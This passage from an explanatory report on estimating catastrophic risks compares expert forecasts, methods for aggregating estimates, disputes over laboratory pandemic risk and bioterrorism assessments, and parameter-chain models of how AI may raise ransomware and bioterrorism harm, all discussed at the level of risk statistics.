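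By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions, but they would fail to predict an unprecedented disaster.

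Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

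The experts' better results on AI are a modest reason to take their other AI forecasts more seriously, but they cover only four related benchmarks, and forecasting progress in mathematics is very different from forecasting mass death. The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't use short-term scores to tell which group is right about extinction. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and even those are mostly about the pace of technology and smaller disasters.

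### Combining estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

When experts disagree this much, the rule for combining their answers can affect the result more than any single expert's answer. Suppose the five specialists at the dam estimate that a night-time breach would kill 20, 100, 200, 1,000 and 50,000 people. The last expert assumes that a second dam downstream would also fail. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five numbers, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms and converting back.

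| Rule | Combined estimate | If the highest estimate were 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10,264 | 100,264 |
| Geometric mean | 457 | 725 |
| Median | 200 | 200 |

The mean is more than ten times what four of the five specialists estimated, because the fifth estimate makes up nearly all of it. If each specialist is equally likely to be right, the mean is still the correct figure for expected deaths, since there is a one in five chance of 50,000 deaths. If the fifth specialist has made a mistake, such as adding a zero, the median is a much better summary. The choice depends on why the specialists disagree, so the engineers should ask about the second dam before averaging the estimates.

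The same applies to probabilities. For extinction from AI by 2030, the mean of the two groups' medians in the tournament is about 0.01%, while the geometric mean is about 0.0014%, roughly a seventh as large. In the short-term results, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. This supports using the median for ordinary questions, but it isn't evidence that the median works well for rare disasters, because the median ignores how extreme the highest forecasts are.

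Geometric means also cause problems when used to combine probabilities. Colson and Cooke give the example of 0.01 and 0.99, which have an arithmetic mean of 0.5 and a geometric mean of about 0.1. But if these are two experts' probabilities that an event will happen, their probabilities that it won't are 0.99 and 0.01, which also have a geometric mean of about 0.1. The two results must add up to 1, so the analyst has to rescale them, and both become 0.5. The geometric mean is also zero if a single expert says the event is impossible, whatever the others think. Williams and colleagues avoided geometric averaging of whole distributions partly for this reason.

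Analysts also go wrong by averaging the ends of intervals. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead keeps most of the probability in the experts' original ranges. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, averaging the ends scored below 0.05 on calibration in 18 cases, while averaging the distributions never scored below 0.04. Defenders of averaging the ends say that it avoids needlessly wide ranges.

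## What happens when different methods are applied to the same unprecedented event?

Estimates of the risk from human-caused pandemics can differ by a factor of millions, even when they are based on the same accident records. All the historical cases of such a pandemic are disputed, so analysts have tried multiplying chains of parameters, fitting power laws and conducting surveys. Most of the disagreement comes from a few parameters for which nobody has good data.

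### Two chains from the same accident records

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make certain viruses more transmissible or more harmful. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and used a parameter chain to illustrate the risk. High-containment laboratories in the United States had reported four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years between 2004 and 2010, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5–60%. Multiplying the two probabilities implies a roughly 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

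To estimate severity, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected. They give the toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The 2 million looks like a mistake, because the lowest inputs multiply to about 17 million. The 17 million figure also fits their expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

The following month, Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* used the same records to estimate the risk at one laboratory in Rotterdam that did such experiments. Fouchier worked in this field and said so in the paper. The table shows where the two calculations differ.

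| Link | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant infections, 2004–2010 | 4 | Fewer than 1, as none involved a virus | 4 times |
| People with access to the laboratory | About 34, the US average | 10 | 3.4 times |
| Extra equipment and training | Not included | Assumed | 10 times |
| Vaccination of staff | Not included | 65% effective | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | Not included | 80% effective | 5 times |
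| Infected worker less contagious | Not included | Assumed | 100 times |
| Quarantine | Not included | At most one contact instead of about 100 | 100 times |
| Virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | Not included | Assumed | 2 times |
| **Chance of a pandemic per year** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million times |

Three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000 in the gap between the two estimates. Without them, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400. The entire gap comes from the frequency estimates. Fouchier also called the assumed infection and fatality rates unrealistic but offered no alternatives.

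In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called both the factor of 10 and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the infection before it spreads, which had not happened in several past accidents. They thought drugs and vaccines would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less contagious, not 100 times. Some of the protection is also counted twice, because many of the workers in the original accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment.

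They also objected to the starting rate. With no infections on record, the rule of three gives an upper limit three times as high as Fouchier's. The count of laboratory-years should also be limited to high-containment laboratories that work on viruses, but nobody had published that number. Records from a US government institute showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. That is roughly 700 times Fouchier's starting rate, partly because many people with access to a laboratory spend little time in it.

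The most damaging objection concerns accidents outside the laboratory. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material elsewhere, believing it was safe. Fouchier's safeguards would not protect the people who received such material. Together, the safeguards reduce the estimated risk by a factor of about 1.4 million. But if even one infection in 1,000 happened where none of them applied, they could not reduce the total risk by more than a factor of 1,000.

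Fouchier was right that an average American laboratory is a poor reference class for an unusually well-protected one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that the safeguards deserve some credit. But the consultancy Gryphon Scientific later estimated the chance of an accidental pandemic from this kind of research at 0.002–0.1% a year for the whole United States, which is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure than to Fouchier's. Even if 100 laboratories shared the lowest of those risks equally, the risk for each would be about 7,000 times Fouchier's highest figure.

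Daniel Rozell, quoted in the ethics review *Gain-of-Function Research*, remarks that 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe. If a calculation gives a risk of one accident in that time, the chance that it contains a mistake is far larger than the risk itself. A reader who is 99.9% sure that Fouchier is right, and gives a 0.1% chance to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, should put the overall risk at about one in 10 million a year, some 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure.

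### Three methods for one extinction risk

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the probability that biological weapons or research would destroy humanity. They used a survey, a model of research accidents, and a power law applied separately to terrorism and war.

| Method | Main inputs | Final link | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
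| Survey | Guesses by participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford | None | 0.05–2% |
| Research accidents | 0.016–0.8% chance of a pandemic each year | 1 in 10,000 pandemics destroys humanity | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Power law, terrorism | One attack a year, α = 0.5 | 10% of attacks that kill over 5 billion | 0.014% |
| Power law, war | One war every two years, α = 0.41, biological weapons cause 10% of the worst | 10% of wars that kill over 5 billion | 0.005% |

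The survey's range combines answers to two questions. Participants gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 and 0.05% for extinction from a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that nobody had calibrated the participants or adjusted the results for who chose to respond.

The research-accident model starts from Gryphon's estimate of 0.002–0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this range to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. They call the final 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary" but regard it as very conservative.

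Under the power law for terrorism, the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is 5 billion to the power of −0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. This assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but in the data that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite for the rate of attacks, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 killed anybody. Counting only fatal attacks would lower the result by a factor of about 40. The calculation also takes a curve fitted to much smaller attacks and extends it, with no cap, to a death toll close to the world's population.

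The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 12,500. Millett and Snyder-Beattie keep the results separate and check whether a decision would be the same under each one, using a hypothetical $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 1%. If future generations count, the programme would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $1,600, depending on the model. Preventing attacks that kill tens of thousands would cost at least $250,000 per year of life saved, so the programme looks worthwhile under every model.

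That conclusion depends on the value of future lives. If benefits lose 5% of their value for each year of delay, the cost per year of life is $1,300–$52,000 under the survey and $190,000 to $16 million under the other models. Only the survey's estimates fall below the $100,000 benchmark for good value in healthcare, so at this discount rate the choice of method determines whether the spending meets it.

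Millett and Snyder-Beattie also argue that "uncertainty is not cause for reassurance", because doubt about a very low estimate usually raises the expected risk. The same effect makes the mean of a lognormal distribution higher than its median. But their argument doesn't show how much higher the risk is, and they acknowledge that better vaccines and surveillance could make the true risk many orders of magnitude lower.

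The methods' estimates differ much less on how often a pandemic would happen than on how likely one would be to cause human extinction. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports that the Oxford participants also gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100. That is about 0.1% a year, well within the accident model's range of 0.016–0.8% a year for pandemics of any size. Dividing their 2% for extinction by this 10% suggests, very roughly, that they expected one in five such pandemics to cause extinction. The accident model's assumed figure is one in 10,000, though it includes milder pandemics.

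Later forecasts of frequency are in a similar range. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts forecasts of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity into yearly risks. For 2030–2050, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a risk of 0.06% a year and the biosecurity experts' forecasts imply 0.35%. There were only 14 experts, so the difference between the groups is uncertain.

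### Attackers who adapt

Unlike an accident, an attacker may respond to better safeguards by choosing another target. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Experts gave probabilities for each step of an attack, including the terrorists' choices, and a model combined these with estimates of the harm.

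DHS had asked the National Research Council to review the method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. Its central criticism, in the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, was that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much harm each choice would do. The reviewers said that DHS should not base decisions on the assessment until it fixed the problems.

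Suppose an attack on target A would kill 100 people and an attack on target B would kill 1,000. Experts think there is a 90% chance that an attacker would choose A. Protection would reduce the toll to 10 at A or 50 at B.

| Defence | Expected deaths if the probabilities stay fixed | Deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 1,000 |
| Protect A | 109 | 1,000 |
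| Protect B | 95 | 100 |

Protecting A seems almost as useful as protecting B if the probabilities are fixed, but it achieves nothing against an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible.

The reviewers proposed three replacement models that calculate the attacker's choice instead of taking it as an input. One is a decision tree in which the attacker always takes the most damaging branch. Another finds the defences that minimise harm from an attacker who can see them and respond. The third uses game theory and repeats the calculation with many random values for the harm, so that the results include threats that are nearly as bad as the worst. The reviewers also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and look for weaknesses.

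Five of the reviewers made the case more bluntly in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that before September 11, experts would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center as a target and using aeroplanes as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is weaker than it seems, because any single plot in a long list should have a low probability, and the total risk comes from adding up the whole list. The better objection is that the probabilities did not account for what the attackers wanted.

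DHS (2008) rejected that description in its technical response to a draft of the review. It said that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and abilities when they gave their probabilities. It argued that the proposed models amount to worst-case planning because they assume attackers know which choice would do the most damage, which even the US government could not always predict after years of modelling. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that attackers *expect*, which DHS did not have.

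The response also disputed the charge of widespread errors, acknowledging one mistake that had not affected the results. It said the reviewers had examined the wrong version of a disease model, and noted that their interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". In its public *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations.

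DHS had a good point about attackers' limited knowledge. The last column of the example is a worst case, and a real attacker might well choose A by mistake or for political reasons. But the department's defence holds only under the conditions the analysts had in mind. A fixed probability, however well informed, doesn't change when the government protects a target, and the assessment was meant to guide investments in that protection.

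Adaptive attackers make it harder to separate frequency from severity. If better security stops small attacks but leads a determined group to plan a larger one, attacks become rarer while the average toll rises. Base rates from the earlier period would then be too high for frequency and too low for severity.

### Thorstad's objections to high estimates

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over roughly the next century. "Existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's potential. His estimate is about 240 times Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest power-law result and 20,000 times their lowest accident result.

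Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, reviewed Ord's arguments and found little to support so high a number. Past laboratory escapes show that accidents happen, but not that one could end civilization. The Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, but an expert he quotes judged that they never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Gryphon's thousand-page assessment did not mention existential risk, and its highest modelled toll was 80 million. Thorstad also considers Millett and Snyder-Beattie's much lower estimates poorly supported.

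The best reply came from a reader of the essay, who pointed out that Ord's estimate covers the whole period to 2100. Biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than biology today, but we can't yet have evidence of its effects. The failures of a Soviet programme that used 1980s science are therefore weak evidence about what a similar programme could do a century later. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly note that their own models use historical data and so leave out the technological change they consider the main source of future risk.

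This reply shows that "very low risk" does not follow from "no evidence so far", but it does not support 1 in 30 over 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000. Another reader noted that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too. Thorstad's claim that most experts are sceptical is less secure than the criticism of Ord's reasoning, because the essay bases that claim on selected papers and expert opinions instead of a representative survey. Ord's number is best read as one person's judgement. Showing that it lacks support is a reason to give it less weight, but not to adopt a particular lower number.

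### Agreement between methods

Two of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods give overlapping ranges, but the overlap is very weak evidence for either estimate because it depends on a guess. The accident model gives up to 0.008% per century, and the power laws give 0.005–0.014%. The accident model's figure rests on the guess that one pandemic in 10,000 would destroy humanity. If the guess were one in 100, the model would give 0.016–0.8%, and the ranges would no longer overlap.

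Shared inputs can also make two methods agree on a wrong answer. If two engineers at the invented dam both use a fatality rate of 10% when the true rate is 1%, their death tolls will be ten times too high but may still match exactly. Suppose each of two methods has a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of 100. If their errors are independent, the geometric mean of the two results has a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of about 26. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, that factor is 79, so the second method improves the estimate very little.

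Surveys can also share inputs, though this is harder to see, because people who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. Ord's 1 in 30 is close to the 2% from the Oxford conference, but Ord worked at the institute that ran the survey, so the two are not independent. DHS reported that its own simpler analysis had confirmed 75–80% of its rankings. That would be good evidence that the complicated calculations hadn't distorted the results, but if both analyses relied on the same expert judgements, it wouldn't show that those judgements were right.

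Researchers who share data can still disagree, as Fouchier's dispute with Lipsitch and Inglesby shows. It is more useful to compare methods on each step of an estimate separately. For the frequency of an engineered pandemic, the accident model and the forecasts use fairly different reasoning, so their rough agreement is modest evidence that a yearly chance between 0.01% and 1% is reasonable. All the methods for estimating the chance that such a pandemic would kill everyone depend on judgement or on extrapolation far beyond the data, so even close agreement between them would be weak evidence.

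## How are parameter chains used to size AI-enabled attacks?

To estimate the harm from AI-enabled attacks, analysts can start with attacks people could carry out without AI, then ask how AI would change each parameter in the chain. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, have done this for cybercrime. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did the same for lone terrorists who try to start an epidemic.

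In SaferAI's worked example and Righetti's main scenario, AI makes successful attacks several times more frequent but adds little or nothing to the harm from each one. The 90% ranges of both estimates span a factor of about 100 or more. Existing records can partly test the starting figures but are a poor test of what AI adds.

### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues set out SaferAI's general method in December 2025. It has six steps:

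1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, so they keep only a few that are realistic, common and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into risk factors that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate a baseline for each factor, meaning its value when attackers get no real help from AI.
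4. Choose indicators of AI ability, which in practice are benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to test AI.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI with a given benchmark score. The increase over the baseline is the uplift.
6. Combine the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation.

The simulation repeatedly calculates one product:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

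The first three factors give the frequency of successful attacks, and only the last measures how severe an attack is if it succeeds. Because the result is a yearly average, it can be the same for rare, catastrophic attacks as for frequent, minor ones, which is the drawback Kaplan and Garrick saw in multiplying probability by consequence.

### The ransomware baseline

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. In their worked example, a ransomware gang of about ten people breaks into companies with revenues of $10–50 million through flaws in internet-facing software, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom.

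| Link | Most likely value | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this type | 10 | 1–40 | Number of ransomware criminals, multiplied by several assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 | Compromise between three rough calculations |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Not given | Nine steps, with estimates of 50–90% each |
| Ransom, averaged over payers and non-payers | $165,000 | $50,000–400,000 | Surveys, and an assumption that 30% of victims pay |
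| Cost of recovery | $650,000 | $300,000–1.5 million | Survey of victims |
| **Damage per year** | **$102 million** | | Product |

The number of gangs is itself calculated from a chain of parameters. The researchers assumed there were 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware that other groups develop, and that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs. They then multiplied by the shares that attack companies of this size (40%), both steal and encrypt data (40%), and get in through software flaws (29%). They got the low end of the range by setting several of the shares low at once, and the high end by setting several high at once. If the shares vary independently, the true 90% range is narrower than 1 to 40.

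Nobody has good data on the number of attempted attacks, because criminals rarely disclose the ones that fail. Victims' statistics don't help, since some seem to count every scan or phishing email as an attack. The researchers estimated 150 attempts a year from the gang's working hours, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. They chose 200, giving most weight to the estimate from working hours.

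This estimate could be much too high or too low depending on what counts as one attacker. At 200 attempts a year and a 6.4% success rate, each gang succeeds about 13 times a year. LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. If each affiliate was a whole gang, the model's success count is about four times too high. If each was one person in a gang of ten, the gang would have had over 30 victims a year, more than twice the model's count. The researchers define an affiliate as a gang when they count attackers, but treat the historical records as figures for individuals when they estimate attempts.

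SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is some reassurance against gross errors, but one expert's reaction to three numbers can't show that the other nine were accurate.

### Benchmarks as inputs

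To estimate uplift, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench has about 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws that an AI has to find, exploit or repair. For each risk factor, experts considered about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They estimated, for example, how likely a gang would be to break in if a given task were the hardest its AI could reliably solve.

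Analysts can reuse these estimates for new AI models by testing each model on the benchmark and looking up the corresponding risk, without asking the experts again. This works only if the benchmark measures something that matters for the risk factor and analysts can tell clearly from a score which tasks the AI can do.

Both conditions are doubtful. BountyBench doesn't rank its 47 tasks by difficulty, so the researchers used an AI to rank them. The best system they knew of had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

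Benchmarks are a particularly weak guide to severity. The researchers linked ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, but they concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Some of their experts argued that a ransom depends on what the company can afford, and that a larger demand might put it out of business. Others thought AI could help criminals make crueller threats, such as harming a hospital's patients, and so get far more money. A hacking score does little to settle this disagreement, but it is better evidence of whether an attacker can break in, because that is much closer to what the tasks test.

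The benchmarks can be poorly suited even to estimating frequency. Amateur phishing was the scenario with the largest uplift from late-2025 AI, but neither benchmark tests whether an AI can write a persuasive email.

### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine used the IDEA protocol to estimate uplift for a single scenario, the ransomware gang, which still required 50 sets of estimates from each person in each of two rounds.

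The experts differed most about quantities with no natural maximum, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, and they disagreed more about these as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Their probability estimates stayed closer together, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%. A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value one third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

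For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five security professionals and asking it to answer as each one. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% off. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The total uplift based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the total based on the simulated experts'.

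Moderate differences can produce that gap because the chain multiplies three quantities: gangs, attempts and damage. If the simulated experts' estimates were 54% lower for each, their total would be ten times lower. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The five simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but they were all the same AI model, so they probably shared its errors.

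The table shows the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario. An AI "saturates" a benchmark when it can reliably solve all its tasks. The simple product is the most likely values multiplied together, which is how the researchers calculated their baseline.

| | Without AI | Best AI in October 2025 | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
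| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Simple product, per year | $0.10 billion | $0.26 billion | $0.59 billion |
| 90% range from the simulation | Not given | $9 million–1.7 billion | $30 million–2.9 billion |

Between the first column and the last, the yearly damage grows more than fivefold, but the damage per attack grows by only about a sixth. The simulated experts reasoned that a small company's revenue limits the ransom, and that attackers without AI can already reach most of the company's important systems. The human experts might have predicted a larger rise in damage per attack, since damage was one of the quantities the two groups estimated differently.

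The simple product is only a rough guide. In the simulation, the most likely yearly damage is $103 million for the AI of October 2025 and $196 million for saturation, well below the products in the table, probably because some of the distributions are lopsided. The averages are higher, and with the human experts' estimates, more than three-quarters of the simulated results fall below the average.

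In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it appeared to reduce it. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI could slow skilled attackers down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. At least part of the apparent reduction is therefore an artefact of using different estimators for the baseline and for the estimates with AI. The same problem may have hidden some of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

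Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but they think the results can help show directions and priorities. That seems reasonable for the ransomware scenario, where human and simulated experts both predicted an increase, but less reasonable for the two scenarios where even the direction is uncertain.

### Righetti's bioterrorism model

Righetti had much less data on past attacks. The model covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, which leaves out states and non-contagious agents such as anthrax. It has six parameters: the number of people with a given level of scientific training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

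Righetti drew on case studies of bioterrorism, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists. Where an event had no precedent, he used reference classes from other fields. The main scenario assumes an AI that coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. He defines the laboratory help as enough to let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza in a hypothetical experiment. The figures below assume no new safeguards.

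| | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths if one occurs | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

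The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have less training than people with laboratory doctorates, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to attempt an attack. The death toll of an epidemic is the same in both columns, so expected deaths rise only because epidemics become more frequent. A separate scenario, in which AI also helps discover new viruses, raises expected deaths to 50,000 a year (3,000–984,000).

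At these rates, about 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic, and the remaining year would have perhaps 100,000 to 10 million deaths. A toll of 14,000 in any one year is therefore very unlikely.

Righetti's figure of 14,000 expected deaths a year is also a median across the uncertainty in the estimate. If that uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the published range implies a mean about four times as high, or nearly 60,000. If one accepts Righetti's inputs, the median therefore probably understates the case for safeguards.

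Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. Their median estimate of expected deaths was 2,000 a year without the AI and 8,000 with it. These are close to Righetti's figures, but the reviewers had seen his analysis and estimated the same six parameters. Their agreement is therefore modest evidence that his values weren't eccentric, but very weak evidence that they are right.

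### Dependence between the steps

Yudkowsky's objection to long chains could apply to the nine steps of the ransomware attack. Suppose half of all companies are badly defended, so each step succeeds 90% of the time, and the other half are well defended, so each step succeeds 50% of the time. The average success rate for a step is 70%, and nine independent steps at that rate would give a 4% chance of overall success. The actual chance is 19%, because an attacker who gets past the first few steps is probably inside a badly defended company.

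Murray and colleagues try to avoid this error by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did. That works if the experts fully revise their assumptions about the victim after each step. The baseline estimates suggest that they may not. Roughly half of companies have software that detects intruders across their networks, and the researchers cite this figure in their estimates for three steps. But an attacker who gets past the first of those steps is more likely to be in a company without the software. If the researchers did not allow for this, their 6.4% estimate is too low.

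Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that simpler models of cyber risk often miss dependencies between parameters. One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. SaferAI already uses a simplified network, but it leaves out some links. For instance, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers, even though an easier crime should attract more criminals. If both rise together, very high losses are more likely than if they vary independently.

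A fuller network would need many more estimates from specialists, and Jackson and colleagues note that large networks are also difficult to compute. They describe another approach, which places each risk in a broad band instead of giving it a precise probability. Bands omit some useful detail, but they are closer to the precision that the evidence supports.

Jackson and colleagues also explain why methods from nuclear power don't transfer easily to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, while general-purpose AI can fail, or help an attacker, in ways nobody has specified. They conclude that researchers don't yet agree on what good AI risk modelling looks like. Murray co-wrote the paper, so this is partly the modellers' own assessment of their field.

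### What records can test now

Murray and colleagues propose a test of their own method. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but consistent records of real losses show no rise, that is strong evidence against the model. The principle is good but hard to apply to the ransomware forecast.

The baseline has passed one rough check. The model implies that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year in ransoms. Murray and colleagues scaled this up to an assumed 3,000 ransomware criminals worldwide and got about $600 million, compared with the $813 million that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted in 2024. However, the estimate of ten gangs cancels out of this calculation, so the check doesn't test that estimate. The check also covers only ransoms, which are a fifth of the damage in the model. The rest is recovery costs.

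The uplift is harder to test because these gangs account for so little of the total. Their ransoms come to about $21 million a year in the baseline. If AI doubled that, worldwide payments would rise by less than 3%, and a tenfold increase would add about 23%. Both changes are smaller than the 36% fall in payments from 2023 to 2024. Recovery costs also vary widely. In surveys by Sophos, a security company, the average rose from $1.82 million in 2023 to $2.73 million in 2024, then fell to $1.53 million in 2025. With this much variation, a tenfold increase across all ransomware could be detected, since it would push payments above $8 billion, but the same increase in one type of gang could not.

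We can't check the forecast of damage with new benchmark scores either, because a higher score shows only which column of the forecast applies. An AI could saturate both benchmarks and the forecast could still be wrong. The study's figures for the best AI date from October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and the best recorded BountyBench result was 12.5%. AI has improved a great deal since then, so saturation is no longer a remote possibility.

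To test the forecast of damage, analysts would need data on losses from after attackers had adopted the stronger AI, collected in the same way as the earlier figures and broken down by type of attack. The losses in the study are mostly from 2023 to early 2025, so they are evidence about the baseline. The model also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve in response. So if losses stayed flat, the experts might have overestimated the uplift, AI companies' safeguards might have limited attackers' access, or defenders might have used AI too. Jackson and colleagues list validation as one of the field's open problems.

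The record is even less informative for bioterrorism. The chance of ten years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 98.5% under Righetti's baseline and about 90% with the AI coach, so a decade without such an epidemic would barely help to show which estimate is more accurate.

Researchers can test some links much sooner. Righetti's laboratory threshold is defined as the result of a randomised trial, so a trial with safe materials could measure that step directly. Cybersecurity researchers could compare how often people break into test networks with and without AI. These experiments would measure what people can do with AI, but they wouldn't measure how many people would try or how much harm a successful attack would cause.

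## What do forecasters and reference classes say about AI-enabled disasters?

Specialists and skilled forecasters put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at roughly 0.3%, and at 1% or more if AI greatly helps attackers. They disagree much more about larger AI disasters. Reference classes imply a chance of human extinction from AI anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in six, which is too wide a range to resolve the disagreement.

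### Epidemics

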